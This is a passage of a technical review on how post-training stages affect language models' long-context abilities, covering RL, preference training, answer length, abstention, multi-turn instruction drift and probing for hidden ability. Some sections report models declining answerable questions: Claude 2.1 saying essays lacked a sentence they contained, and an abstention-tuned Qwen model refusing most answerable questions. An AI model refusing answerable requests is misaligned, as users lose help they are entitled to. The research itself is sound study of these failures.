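LongBench-Chat has only 50 questions, so the 14B model's gain could easily be due to chance. The other two gains are larger, and they show that people's preferences about answers carried over to long inputs. They don't show that the models could find more in those inputs, because a clearer, better organized answer would earn a higher grade even if the model's recall had not changed. All three models had also gone through SFT on inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, so they met Meta's condition.

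*Apertus 1.5* has the most informative series of scores. After the two rounds of SFT described earlier, the Swiss team applied RL with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics, code and checkable instructions. They then applied preference optimization, in which a language model graded answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the team trained on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Neither the RL nor the preference optimization used long documents.

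| After | 8B, RULER at 262K | 8B, HELMET at 128K | 70B, RULER at 262K | 70B, HELMET at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension | 54.8 | 36.5 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 8.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.7 |
| Long-context SFT | 44.9 | 21.1 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 48.8 | 19.7 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Preference optimization | 50.4 | 23.1 | 45.6 | 42.1 |

The 8B model lost 13 points on HELMET over post-training, all of them in the first round of SFT. Testing only the first and last checkpoints would not show which stage caused the loss. The later stages either changed little or helped. In the RL stage, scores on the two benchmarks changed slightly in opposite directions, but with one run per model, these changes could be noise.

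The rise from 34.7 to 42.1 after preference optimization is harder to dismiss, but it seems to reflect an improvement in the answers themselves and probably not better access to distant text. The 70B model's RULER score barely moved at 128K (66.0 to 65.9), and its HELMET score also rose by 4.4 points at 8K. In the 8B model, the HELMET gain was larger at 8K than at 128K. The 70B model's answers on a general chat test averaged 253 tokens after the RL stage and 495 after preference optimization. Three of the HELMET settings scored answers by word overlap with a reference, so some of the gain may come from answers that were no longer too short.

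Based on these results, short preference data seems unlikely to do serious harm when the model has already had long-context SFT, but the effect without it is still unknown. In the same measurements, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scores 62.4 on RULER at 64K as a base model and 26.1 as a finished instruction model. Even at 8K, the finished model scores 27 points lower than the base. Ai2 applied SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards between the two versions, and other researchers could test its published checkpoints to find out which stage caused the drop.

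### Separating reinforcement learning from fine-tuning

Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, ran the cleanest test of whether skills learned on short inputs carry over to long ones. They used questions about collections of scientific articles, such as which article has the fewest authors. The full articles averaged 83,000 tokens. Each collection also had a "proxy", a description of about 660 tokens containing the titles, authors and references needed to answer. Both versions require the same reasoning, but with the proxy the model doesn't have to find anything in a long text.

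They first trained two models on the proxies by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that matched the correct one. The trained model then wrote solutions based on the proxies, and the researchers used these in SFT with the full articles as input. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on 840 test questions:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, proxy | Qwen3-4B, full text | Gemma 3 4B, proxy | Gemma 3 4B, full text |
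|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 3.0 |
| RL on proxies | 91.5 | 29.0 | 88.5 | 8.0 |
| SFT on full texts | 77.5 | 46.3 | 65.2 | 37.3 |
| RL on proxies, then SFT on full texts | 88.5 | 46.5 | 69.8 | 43.7 |
| RL on full texts | 66.1 | 32.9 | 39.9 | 5.5 |

Reinforcement learning on short inputs raised Qwen's proxy score by 24 points. Its full-text score fell from 30.8 to 29.0, but each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop is too small to distinguish from chance. For this model and task, short RL had no detectable effect on long-context performance. Gemma gained 54 points on the proxies and 5 on the full texts.

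In the SFT rows, Qwen learned to do much better on the full articles from a few thousand examples. Reinforcement learning still contributed, because it produced the solutions used for SFT. When a much larger Qwen model wrote the solutions from the proxies instead, Qwen3-4B reached only 38.8. But when the solutions came from reinforcement learning, it hardly mattered whether Qwen's own weights had been through reinforcement learning first (46.3 without it, 46.5 with it). Reinforcement learning would therefore seem less important if it were removed only from the model's own training than if its solutions were removed from the SFT data.

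The size of the gains is uncertain. The paper sets a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer but reports average reasoning lengths above 5,000 tokens for two of the trained models, so the limit can't have applied to every model. The untrained Qwen model averaged 1,744 tokens, and the best version averaged 617. If the limit did apply to the untrained model, some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished.

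Reinforcement learning directly on the full texts achieved little, probably because this kind of training learns from differences among several attempts at the same question, in this case eight. Gemma answered only 3% of the full-text questions correctly at the start. If every question were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on 78% of them. The researchers gave partial credit for partly correct answers, which should help, but a model that almost never succeeds still produces few good answers to reinforce.

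### Preference training on long inputs

Preference data can include long sequences. *Thomson* (2026) describes a second DPO stage with sequences of up to 64K tokens, meant to train a model for long research tasks. Trustworthy preferences about answers to long inputs are hard to get, and two earlier methods solved this problem in different ways.

*LongReward* (2024) uses a strong language model to score answers separately for helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness. To check faithfulness, it splits each answer into statements and compares each one with passages retrieved from the source document. It then uses the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. After this training, two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters did about 5% better on long tasks than the SFT versions they started from. Those versions had already had long-context SFT, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference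 optimization.

*LongPO* (2025) trains a model on its own answers, without an outside judge. The model answers a question twice, once with a whole long document and once with only the relevant part. Training treats the second answer as the preferred one and makes the model more likely to give it when it sees the whole document. The method also extends the penalty for drift to long inputs by keeping the model close to what the original model would have said about the short version. The researchers used this method to extend Mistral-7B's context to 512K tokens and reported better results than with ordinary SFT or DPO.

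*LongPO* takes its preferred answers from the model itself, so it trains the model to do with a long document what it already does with a short one, rather than teaching it how to answer the questions. This still improves long-context ability, because a user with a long document doesn't know in advance which page the model needs. *LongReward* could in principle teach more, since its judge is a stronger model, but its DPO step also uses pairs of answers that the trained model wrote.

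### Verifiable rewards on long documents

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards avoids the problem that reward models have with long inputs, because the automatic check doesn't need to process the document. Most recent long-context RL works this way.

*QwenLong-L1* (2025) started from models of 14 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training began with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, then increased the limit to 60,000. The training set has just 1,591 questions about long documents, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which uses the same data as a baseline. The trained models scored four to five points higher than the original models on average across seven tests of document question answering.

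*LoongRL* (2025) made its questions harder to find by hiding them behind chains of random identifiers. The model has to follow the right chain through the text to learn which question to answer before it can look for the facts. The public training set has about 15,000 questions, all in contexts of 16K tokens. Ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 23.5 and 21.1 points on questions that combine facts from several documents. They also did well at 128K, eight times the training length.

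The starting models probably explain much of the difference between gains of four or five points and gains of over twenty. *QwenLong-L1* began with models that already wrote out long chains of reasoning, whereas *LoongRL* began with chat models that mostly did not. Part of what *LoongRL* taught may be the general habit of planning and checking before answering. Giving the same chat models the same amount of RL on short problems would show how much of the gain needed long inputs. The proxy experiment suggests that most of the gain could have needed them, although it used a different task and smaller models.

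The training inputs contained no distances beyond 16K tokens, so the training can't have given the models direct practice in attending to text 100,000 tokens away. To generalize to 128K, they must have relied on the ability that context extension and the position settings had already provided, and the training gave them a better procedure for using it.

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) applied a larger training recipe to a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and reported an average gain of 9.9 points on long-context tests. Because the starting model already reasoned at length, a switch from short answers to long ones can't explain this gain. But the recipe changed both the training questions and the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the overall gain doesn't separate their effects. An average over several tests also doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it never could before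 or became more reliable on those it sometimes solved.

Some studies combine SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) in a way that makes RL look more effective than it was. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two stages together raised a model's average RULER score from 64.5 to 74.8, and its score at 128K from 11.0 to 44.5. SFT alone had already improved long-context performance, and RL added further gains. Applying the same RL directly to the starting model gave a worse balance between long and short tasks, so the value of the RL stage depended on the SFT before it.

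### RLHF by itself

None of these experiments measured long-context ability immediately before and after RLHF in the narrow sense. *LongReward* and Apertus used preferences from language models and trained on pairs. The verifiable-reward methods use no human preferences. The Llama-2 comparison by Liu and colleagues included RLHF, but only together with SFT.

Qwen2.5-Turbo comes closest to a test of how RLHF affects long-context ability. Alibaba trained its reward model on preference pairs labelled by people and by automatic methods, then used it for online reinforcement learning on short instructions. But the published before-and-after scores don't show how this online stage affected long-context ability, because they come from the million-token models' training on fixed pairs.

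The results for DPO may not carry over to online RLHF. DPO with fixed pairs ends after a set amount of data, while online RLHF keeps generating new answers and can go on raising the reward until the developer stops it. A long run might make the model drift further on inputs that the penalty doesn't cover. It might also cause less drift, because it trains on answers the model already tends to give. A developer who has kept checkpoints from before and after RLHF could check which happened to that model by running RULER and HELMET on both.

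## Failures in behaviour that only post-training teaches

Models learn to avoid some long-context failures mostly in post-training. A model may stop following an early instruction late in a conversation, stop after two pages when the user asked for twenty, or invent an answer that the document doesn't contain. Ordinary text gives little practice in avoiding these failures, since few web pages open with a rule that the writer then obeys through fifty exchanges with someone else. The first thing to check is therefore what the post-training data covered. When a finished model misses a fact in a long input, it makes more sense to test its base model first, because a base model can already recall such facts and later stages can preserve, damage or improve that ability.

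This is only a presumption, which evidence can overturn, but it also affects which experiment is useful. As with pre-training, leaving out fine-tuning would reveal little. A better experiment would compare two fine-tuning sets that differ in one respect, such as answer length.

### Answer length

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words. The longest answers were only about 2,000 words, although long-context models of the time could take in 100,000 tokens. To find out why, they fine-tuned one base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples. They removed examples with answers above a certain length, using a different limit for each version. They then asked the resulting models for texts of up to 4,000 words.

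| Longest answer in the SFT data | Share of examples kept | Longest answer the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two sets differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest answer doubled. All three models had the same pre-training, so pre-training can't explain the difference. The examples with long answers probably also differed in subject and style, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the models' limits follow the cutoffs so closely.

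To raise the limit, the researchers then had GPT-4o plan long articles and write them a paragraph at a time, which gave them 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained on these examples and the ordinary chat data could write more than 10,000 words.

*WritingBench* (2025) found that most models' outputs still stopped at around 3,000 tokens, with Qwen-Max and LongWriter as the exceptions. It describes both as architecturally optimized for long writing, but Bai and colleagues got LongWriter's longer outputs by changing the training data.

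Reinforcement learning, like SFT, can teach a model to write at length. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used it this way, and its results were worse without continued pre-training first. Earlier stages can therefore affect the quality of a long answer, even if post-training largely determines when the model stops.

### Saying that the answer is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested whether models decline to give a definite answer when a question has none. The researchers compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which other developers had trained from it using SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the tuned models abstained less often than the base model when the supplied text lacked a detail needed to answer. Of the kinds tested, this is the closest to a long-document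 failure. Most of the drop came in SFT, and the researchers suspect that the SFT data contained few questions of this kind.

The comparison with the base model is a little uncertain because the researchers counted any response that avoided a direct answer as an abstention, so a base model might have got credit for rambling. They also found that abstention got worse in the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards, where both checkpoints being compared were already assistants. They suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers discourages a model from admitting uncertainty.

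Post-training isn't the only possible cause here either, since Yang, Huang and colleagues saw a base model get worse at declining such questions during context extension.

Training on examples of abstention doesn't necessarily teach a model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned to abstain when retrieved text lacked the answer. The training mostly made the model less likely to answer in general. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

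*Abstain-R1* (2026) avoided this trade-off with reinforcement learning that included unanswerable questions and rewarded useful clarification. Abstention and accuracy on answerable questions both improved during training. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training on a single unanswerable question changed when a model abstained. Measurements of the model's internal states showed that its detection of faulty premises had not changed, so the training seems to have changed only how the model responded to them.

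### Tasks spread over several turns

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting 600 instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across fifteen models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, models kept about 95% of the score they got with the whole instruction, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

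Distance is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, which appeared even in two-turn conversations. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), a later study of the same effect, the mathematics conversations averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on their own wrong answers.

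Repeating all the pieces in one last message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received only the list of pieces. Nearly half the loss remained, even though everything the model needed was now at the end of the input. Some of the gain may have come from having another attempt.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a misunderstanding between user and model. Using a second component to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop. Both accounts concern how a model handles an incomplete request, which post-training could teach.

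Several studies have changed that training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on single questions. When told to try again after a wrong answer, the trained models repeated themselves more often. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of new answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7%. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with up to one, five or ten attempts per problem. When allowed five attempts in the test, the original model solved 52.3% of the mathematics problems, the model trained on single attempts solved 79.7%, and the one trained on five attempts solved 88.5%. Training with ten attempts brought no significant further gain. Single-attempt training therefore made the model much better overall, but left it worse at revising than training on five attempts did.

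Olmo 3's post-training data consists mainly of single exchanges, so Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, further trained its 7-billion-parameter SFT model on 10,000 artificial conversations of two to eight user turns. A judge compared the model's answers with those of a stronger model that saw only the final request. The Olmo model's win rate rose from 10.0% to 24.1% when the request came at the end of a conversation, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% when it came alone. If the gain had come from more chat data in general, both rates would probably have risen substantially.

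The extra SFT lowered accuracy on a test of single-turn instruction following from 81.3% to 76.7%. Adding the same conversations to the DPO data instead lowered it by only about one point, but also raised the win rate in conversations less, from 37.4% to 39.1%. The test conversations had at most about 4,700 tokens, and each request made sense on its own. The experiment therefore shows that training on conversations improves later answers, but not that it helps a model keep following an early instruction.

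### Instructions from early in a conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether chatbots keep following instructions given at the start of a conversation. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At every round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and checked the reply automatically. Llama-2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The Llama model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, although it was shown that copy's replies but not its system prompt.

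Newer studies with longer conversations have found similar declines. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy fell steadily over conversations of up to 50 turns, even when the model had only one rule to follow. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models asked to play a character gradually became more like they were with no character assigned.

These studies tested finished models, so they can't show which training stage is responsible. Short training conversations are an obvious possible cause, but the failures could also come from how attention works. As a conversation grows, the opening instruction competes with more text for the model's attention. If this is the cause, a model could drop an instruction for the same reason it misses a distant fact, and the weakness could come from the architecture or pre-training.

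Li and colleagues found some support for the attention explanation in Llama-2-7B. In the attention head they illustrate, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the growing text had simply competed for attention, the share would have declined smoothly. The researchers say they observed only that weaker attention and instruction loss occur together. Increasing attention to the system prompt while the model was running also made it follow instructions better. This fits the explanation, but extra attention to a rule might help even if weak attention wasn't the original problem.

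Post-training can also change attention. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta built training conversations in which the replies followed an instruction throughout, although the instruction appeared only in the first turn. After this training, attention to the instruction stayed high for longer in an example where the model had to act as Oscar Wilde. Short training conversations may therefore cause the failure by leaving attention to the instruction weak, in which case both explanations would be right.

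### Separating recall from obedience

To separate the explanations, an experimenter can copy a long conversation at a late turn and continue each copy differently. In one copy, the user makes an ordinary request. In another, the user asks the model to state the rule from the first turn. In a third, the user repeats the rule just before the ordinary request. A fourth copy should have an irrelevant reminder of the same length, to check that the repetition itself makes the difference. If the model breaks the rule in the first copy, the others help to explain why:

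| States the rule when asked | Obeys when the rule is repeated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The rule was too far back for the model to use |
| Yes | Yes | The model could reach the rule, but an ordinary request did not lead it to do so |
| Yes | No | Something other than distance, such as pressure from later messages |
| No | No | Possibly several problems, including a rule the model can't carry out |

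Either weak attention or poor training could produce the second result. A question about the rule directs the model's attention to it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the rule had any influence on the ordinary request.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, ran most of this test on seven models, with 125 requests each. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the pattern was similar in the other models, which could state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. Restating the rule corrected 49 of the 79 failures fully. The first result in the table was therefore rare. However, a response also counted as a failure if it kept the rule but did the requested task badly, so the model may not have broken the rule in some of the 70.

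The length of the conversation also made little difference. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a further test of six models with numerical, format and logical rules, the rate was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 requests at each point, that difference could be chance. With numerical rules at turn 50, the models could always state the rule but broke it in 5 of 24 cases. All five involved counting something in the model's own answer, which language models may also get wrong in a short conversation. A test of this kind therefore also needs the same requests in single-turn conversations for comparison.

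Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, kept the number of turns fixed and changed what the user said. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, and revised the proposals over six turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the constraints was about 0.3 points lower when the user kept asking for more novelty or more components than when the user just said "Continue". The models could still restate the constraints. Reviewing the constraints partway through helped some models but not others.

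GPT-5.4 stretched or broke a constraint in 7.9% of the pressured conversations even though it could restate the constraint, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge for these figures, and a stricter judge gave higher rates for every model. Preference training might teach a model to put the latest request first, which would fit these results, but Kruthof doesn't claim to have found the mechanism.

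To identify the stage responsible, researchers would have to repeat the test on models with different training. They could fine-tune copies of one base model on sets of conversations that have the same rules and total number of tokens but differ in whether the rules must hold for one, ten or fifty turns. If each model followed its instructions for about as long as its training conversations had required, as answer length followed the cutoffs in *LongWriter*, the SFT data would be the main cause. If all the models failed at the same distance, the cause would more likely lie in an earlier stage or the architecture. Testing each model on both many short messages and a few long ones would show whether the number of turns or tokens matters.

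*DIAL* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. It added one to four earlier turns to half of its training requests. This reduced drift in a model whose internal state was adjusted at every token to maintain the desired behaviour. A LoRA version with the same training had to rely on an instruction given only in the first turn, and it still stopped following it from the second turn onwards. The added turns were unrelated to the request, so they may have given the model no practice in following an instruction from several turns earlier.

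## Is the ability gone, or present but not shown?

Suppose a base model answers 80% of the questions about a long report correctly, and the assistant made from it answers 50%. Post-training may have overwritten the weights that the base model used to find distant text. Or the assistant may still be able to find the text, but only when prompted in the right way. The test may also suit the base model better, for example because the assistant writes out its reasoning and hits the length limit before it answers.

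The right repair depends on which of these happened. If the weights have lost the ability, the model needs more long-context training or a different order of stages. If the model has the ability but doesn't use it, a better prompt or a small set of fine-tuning examples could be enough. If the test is at fault, the model needs no repair. The cause also affects how much blame fine-tuning deserves, since the same drop could mean that fine-tuning destroyed long-context ability or, a much weaker claim, that it changed how the model answers by default.

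### Post-trained models that score below their bases

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison. It is a benchmark of twelve datasets in which the model cannot copy the answer from the input. Six test state tracking, where the model must work out the result of a long series of changes, such as cups being shuffled over balls, coins moving between piles, or months of edits to a code file. The other six test pattern learning, where the model must use many examples to predict something new, such as a chess player's next move or how an asset's price will react to a social media post.

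The researchers tested 30 models on inputs from 8K to 512K tokens. Recall scores held up fairly well as inputs grew, but LEAPS scores fell by up to 80% between 8K and 128K. At 512K, commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect recall, but they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy on the tasks involving cups, coins and a simulated stock exchange.

Scores on the twelve datasets have different ranges, so the researchers converted each score *x* to a z-score, (*x* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the dataset's mean and standard deviation across models and lengths. The arrows in this table run from the base model to the post-trained one. The last row is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

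| Model | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.46 → 0.97 | −0.20 → −0.93 | 0.44 → −0.44 | −0.01 → −1.26 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 0.11 → 0.05 | −0.48 → −1.06 | 0.16 → −0.55 | −0.15 → −0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 → 0.31 | −0.20 → −0.46 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.40 |
| Kimi Linear | 0.20 → −0.15 | −0.41 → −0.36 | 0.05 → 0.41 | −0.37 → −0.31 |
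| Simple guessing strategy | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Zero on every question | −1.27 | −1.27 | −2.50 | −2.50 |

Yen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, which both reason at length before answering, scored up to one standard deviation below their base models. Gemma 4 and Kimi Linear, which answer more directly, scored about the same as their base models at 128K. They conclude that current post-training can harm long-context abilities other than recall.

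### What the gap could be measuring

The guessing row weakens that conclusion. At 128K, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron scored close to the guessing strategy, so they had little ability for post-training to remove. The post-trained versions scored well below guessing, which should not happen if a model has only lost track of the cups. Some of their answers must have been missing, unusable or systematically wrong. In an extreme case, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.04 to −2.20 on pattern learning at 128K, close to the score for getting zero on everything.

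Averaging z-scores also magnifies the effect of missing answers. Forecasting scores vary little between models, so a zero there counts as −4.4 standard deviations, compared with only −1.0 for a zero on chess.

Many of the thinking models, especially the Qwen ones, ran out of tokens, so missing answers would be expected. Base models had just enough room for the answer. Instruction-tuned models had 256 extra tokens, and thinking models had about 16,000, along with an instruction to finish within that limit. In one cups question, a Qwen3.5 model was listing swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at swap 817.

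To see whether the output limit was too tight, the researchers varied it from 8K to 32K tokens on inputs of 64K and 128K. Scores sometimes improved between 8K and 16K, then levelled off, and chess at 128K got slightly worse. This rules out the idea that the models needed only slightly more output and that doubling the limit would have closed the gap. But they may still have failed because they ran out of tokens before finishing. At about 20 tokens per swap, copying out every swap in a 128K input would take roughly 128K tokens, four times the largest limit tested.

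The cups stand on 100 tables and the question concerns only one, so about 60 of the roughly 6,400 swaps matter. A model that picked those out first would need little more than 1,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily. On this task, then, the post-trained model's problem may be a poor choice of method.

Scores at shorter lengths also suggest that post-training had not removed the skill. Qwen3.5-35B beat its base at state tracking with 8K inputs and fell behind at 16K. In the older Qwen3-30B family, the base scored −0.37 on state tracking with 64K inputs, the post-trained version that answers directly scored −0.32, and the post-trained thinking version scored −0.65. This comparison is rough because the two post-trained versions may differ in more than their reasoning, but post-training evidently doesn't have to lower the score.

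The pattern-learning result is harder to dismiss, because Qwen3.5-35B was already far behind its base model at 8K. Yen and colleagues found that models sometimes settled on a false rule too early. GPT-OSS-120B identified that the answer equalled the last number in two examples and applied that rule to the question without checking the other examples. A base model that predicts the answer immediately does no reasoning that could lead to this mistake.

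LEAPS also required models to solve the state-tracking tasks without code. The same models could do much better with a programming tool, so the results may understate what they can do in practice. That requirement didn't apply to pattern learning, so it can't explain the gap there.

The order reverses on other tests of the same models. At 128K, Qwen3.5-35B scored 78.3 on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a large graph, while its base model scored 27.9. Its recall was slightly lower than the base model's (93.8 against 98.1). Nemotron's recall fell from 77.0 to 52.0. That drop is better evidence of real damage, because changing the token limit made little difference to recall.

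Every base model scored exactly zero on MRCR, even at 8K, where most of them had nearly perfect recall. This is probably because they didn't answer in the form the grader expected, so the zeros aren't good evidence that post-training created long-context memory.

### Testing both models on equal terms

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a new method for context extension in *Shuffle the Context*. They ran LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-document tasks, only after SFT, because formatting and instruction following would otherwise have heavily confounded the results. They also chose to extend instruction-tuned models partly because these make fewer formatting errors. These choices make the scores more reliable, but the scores can't show what a base model could do.

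A few worked examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, used such examples for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They also compared results question by question. A model that scores 60% both before and after a training stage may have gone from right to wrong on 15% of the questions and from wrong to right on a different 15%, and the average would hide both changes.

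Some of those losses would be lucky guesses that ran out. If a question has *k* options, and accuracy is *a*<sub>pre</sub> before the stage and *a*<sub>post</sub> after it, the share of questions that a model should lose by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}})$$

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model got right by guessing, and the second is the share of all questions it later got wrong. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, the formula gives 5.3%, so lucky guesses would account for about a third of the 15%. The formula assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options, which may not hold if it favours option A when it doesn't know the answer.

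After this correction, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting from instruction tuning, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how models answered. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. The researchers say even the corrected figure may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

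A long-context comparison could test the base model and its assistant version in two formats, plain text with worked examples and chat, and report how many questions each model answered at all. If the assistant matched the base model in plain text but not in chat, the chat format might be the cause. If it scored lower in both formats while answering nearly every question, the test itself would be much less likely to explain the gap.

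### Ways to look for a hidden ability

A fair test can show that the finished model really does worse, but not whether it has lost the ability. Several methods can help with that, and most of them prove more when they succeed than when they fail:

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The model can do the task but needs a cue | Another prompt might still work |
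| Give the base model worked examples | Its earlier low score was partly due to format | It may lack the ability, or the examples may not convey the task |
| Measure how well the model predicts text that depends on distant text | It still uses distant text when continuing a document | It may use distant text less, or training may have changed its predictions in general |
| Train a probe on internal states | The information is there, though the model may not use it | The information is missing, or the probe can't read it |
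| Retrain briefly | The ability was probably intact, if the new data could not have taught it | More or different data might still work |
| Merge with an earlier checkpoint | The damage is reversible | The two sets of weights may be too different to average |

### Changing the prompt

The best-known case is from 2023, when an outside tester placed a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park among essays on startups. Asked what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco was, Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model with a 200,000-token window, often replied that the essays didn't say. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the score rose from 27% to 98% when the company began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

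The weights were the same in both runs, so the model was able to find the sentence in both. Anthropic believes that training meant to stop the model from making claims a document doesn't support also made it reluctant to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. To check this, the company asked about a sentence that belonged to one of the essays and placed that essay at different points in the input. The model answered correctly at every position, with no change to the prompt.

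This is strong evidence that the model had the ability and reasonable evidence about why it didn't show it. But Anthropic didn't publish scores from before the training it suspects, so which stage caused the failure is still a guess. The added words also imply that a relevant sentence exists, so the same prompt could make the model quote something irrelevant when the document has no answer. A full test would have included questions the document doesn't answer.

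A more drastic change is to give the model the relevant passage. *MemTrace* (2026) did this for questions that 13 memory systems had failed even though a simple search could find the evidence. Each system then answered between 80% and 84% of these questions, so the systems could use the evidence once they had it. But a separate search tool had found it, so the result doesn't show that the systems had originally found the evidence themselves and then ignored it.

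### Predicting text instead of answering questions

Another option is to avoid questions altogether. Both models read the same long document, and the experimenter measures how much the distant part helps them to predict each token *x*<sub>t</sub>:

$$g_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{t-K}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The first term uses the whole document so far, and the second uses only the last *K* tokens. A name that appeared 50,000 tokens earlier might have a large gain, while the second half of a common phrase would have almost none. LongCE, one of the methods Li and colleagues used for comparison, applies a similar idea to training by giving more weight to tokens that benefit from long context.

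This test can be run on base models because it needs no instructions. Post-training may make a model worse at predicting ordinary documents, but that should affect its scores both with and without the distant text, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference. If distant text improves the finished model's predictions as much as the base model's on the same tokens, the finished model still uses that text, and its wrong answers must have another cause.

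Scoring possible answers by their likelihood is riskier. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), this method did no better than chance (one in three) for the post-trained Qwen3.5-2B, while a probe of the model's internal states found the right answer 92% of the time on familiar material and 66% on new wording. A low likelihood score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B showed the same mismatch, which post-training can't have caused.

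### Probing internal states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract information from a model's internal vectors. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models either 100 pairs of identifiers or 30 documents and asked a question about one of them. They trained probes to predict the needed item's position from the last token's vector. For the identifiers, there was always a layer from which a probe could identify the position almost perfectly, even when the model answered incorrectly. With documents, too, the best probe was right more often than the model.

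This doesn't quite show that the model had the answer. Lu and colleagues point out that locating a document and answering from it are different skills. Picking one of 30 positions may also be easier than writing the right answer, and choosing the best layer gives the probe an advantage. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing it by probing for the answer itself. On one task, the probe recovered the right value in 74% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

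A probe can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the task. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, therefore requires the probe to find the right answer and to switch to the opposite answer when a small change to the text reverses the facts. Control probes must also stay at chance. In a long-context test, the experimenter could change the one relevant figure on page 30 and check whether the probe's answer changes with it.

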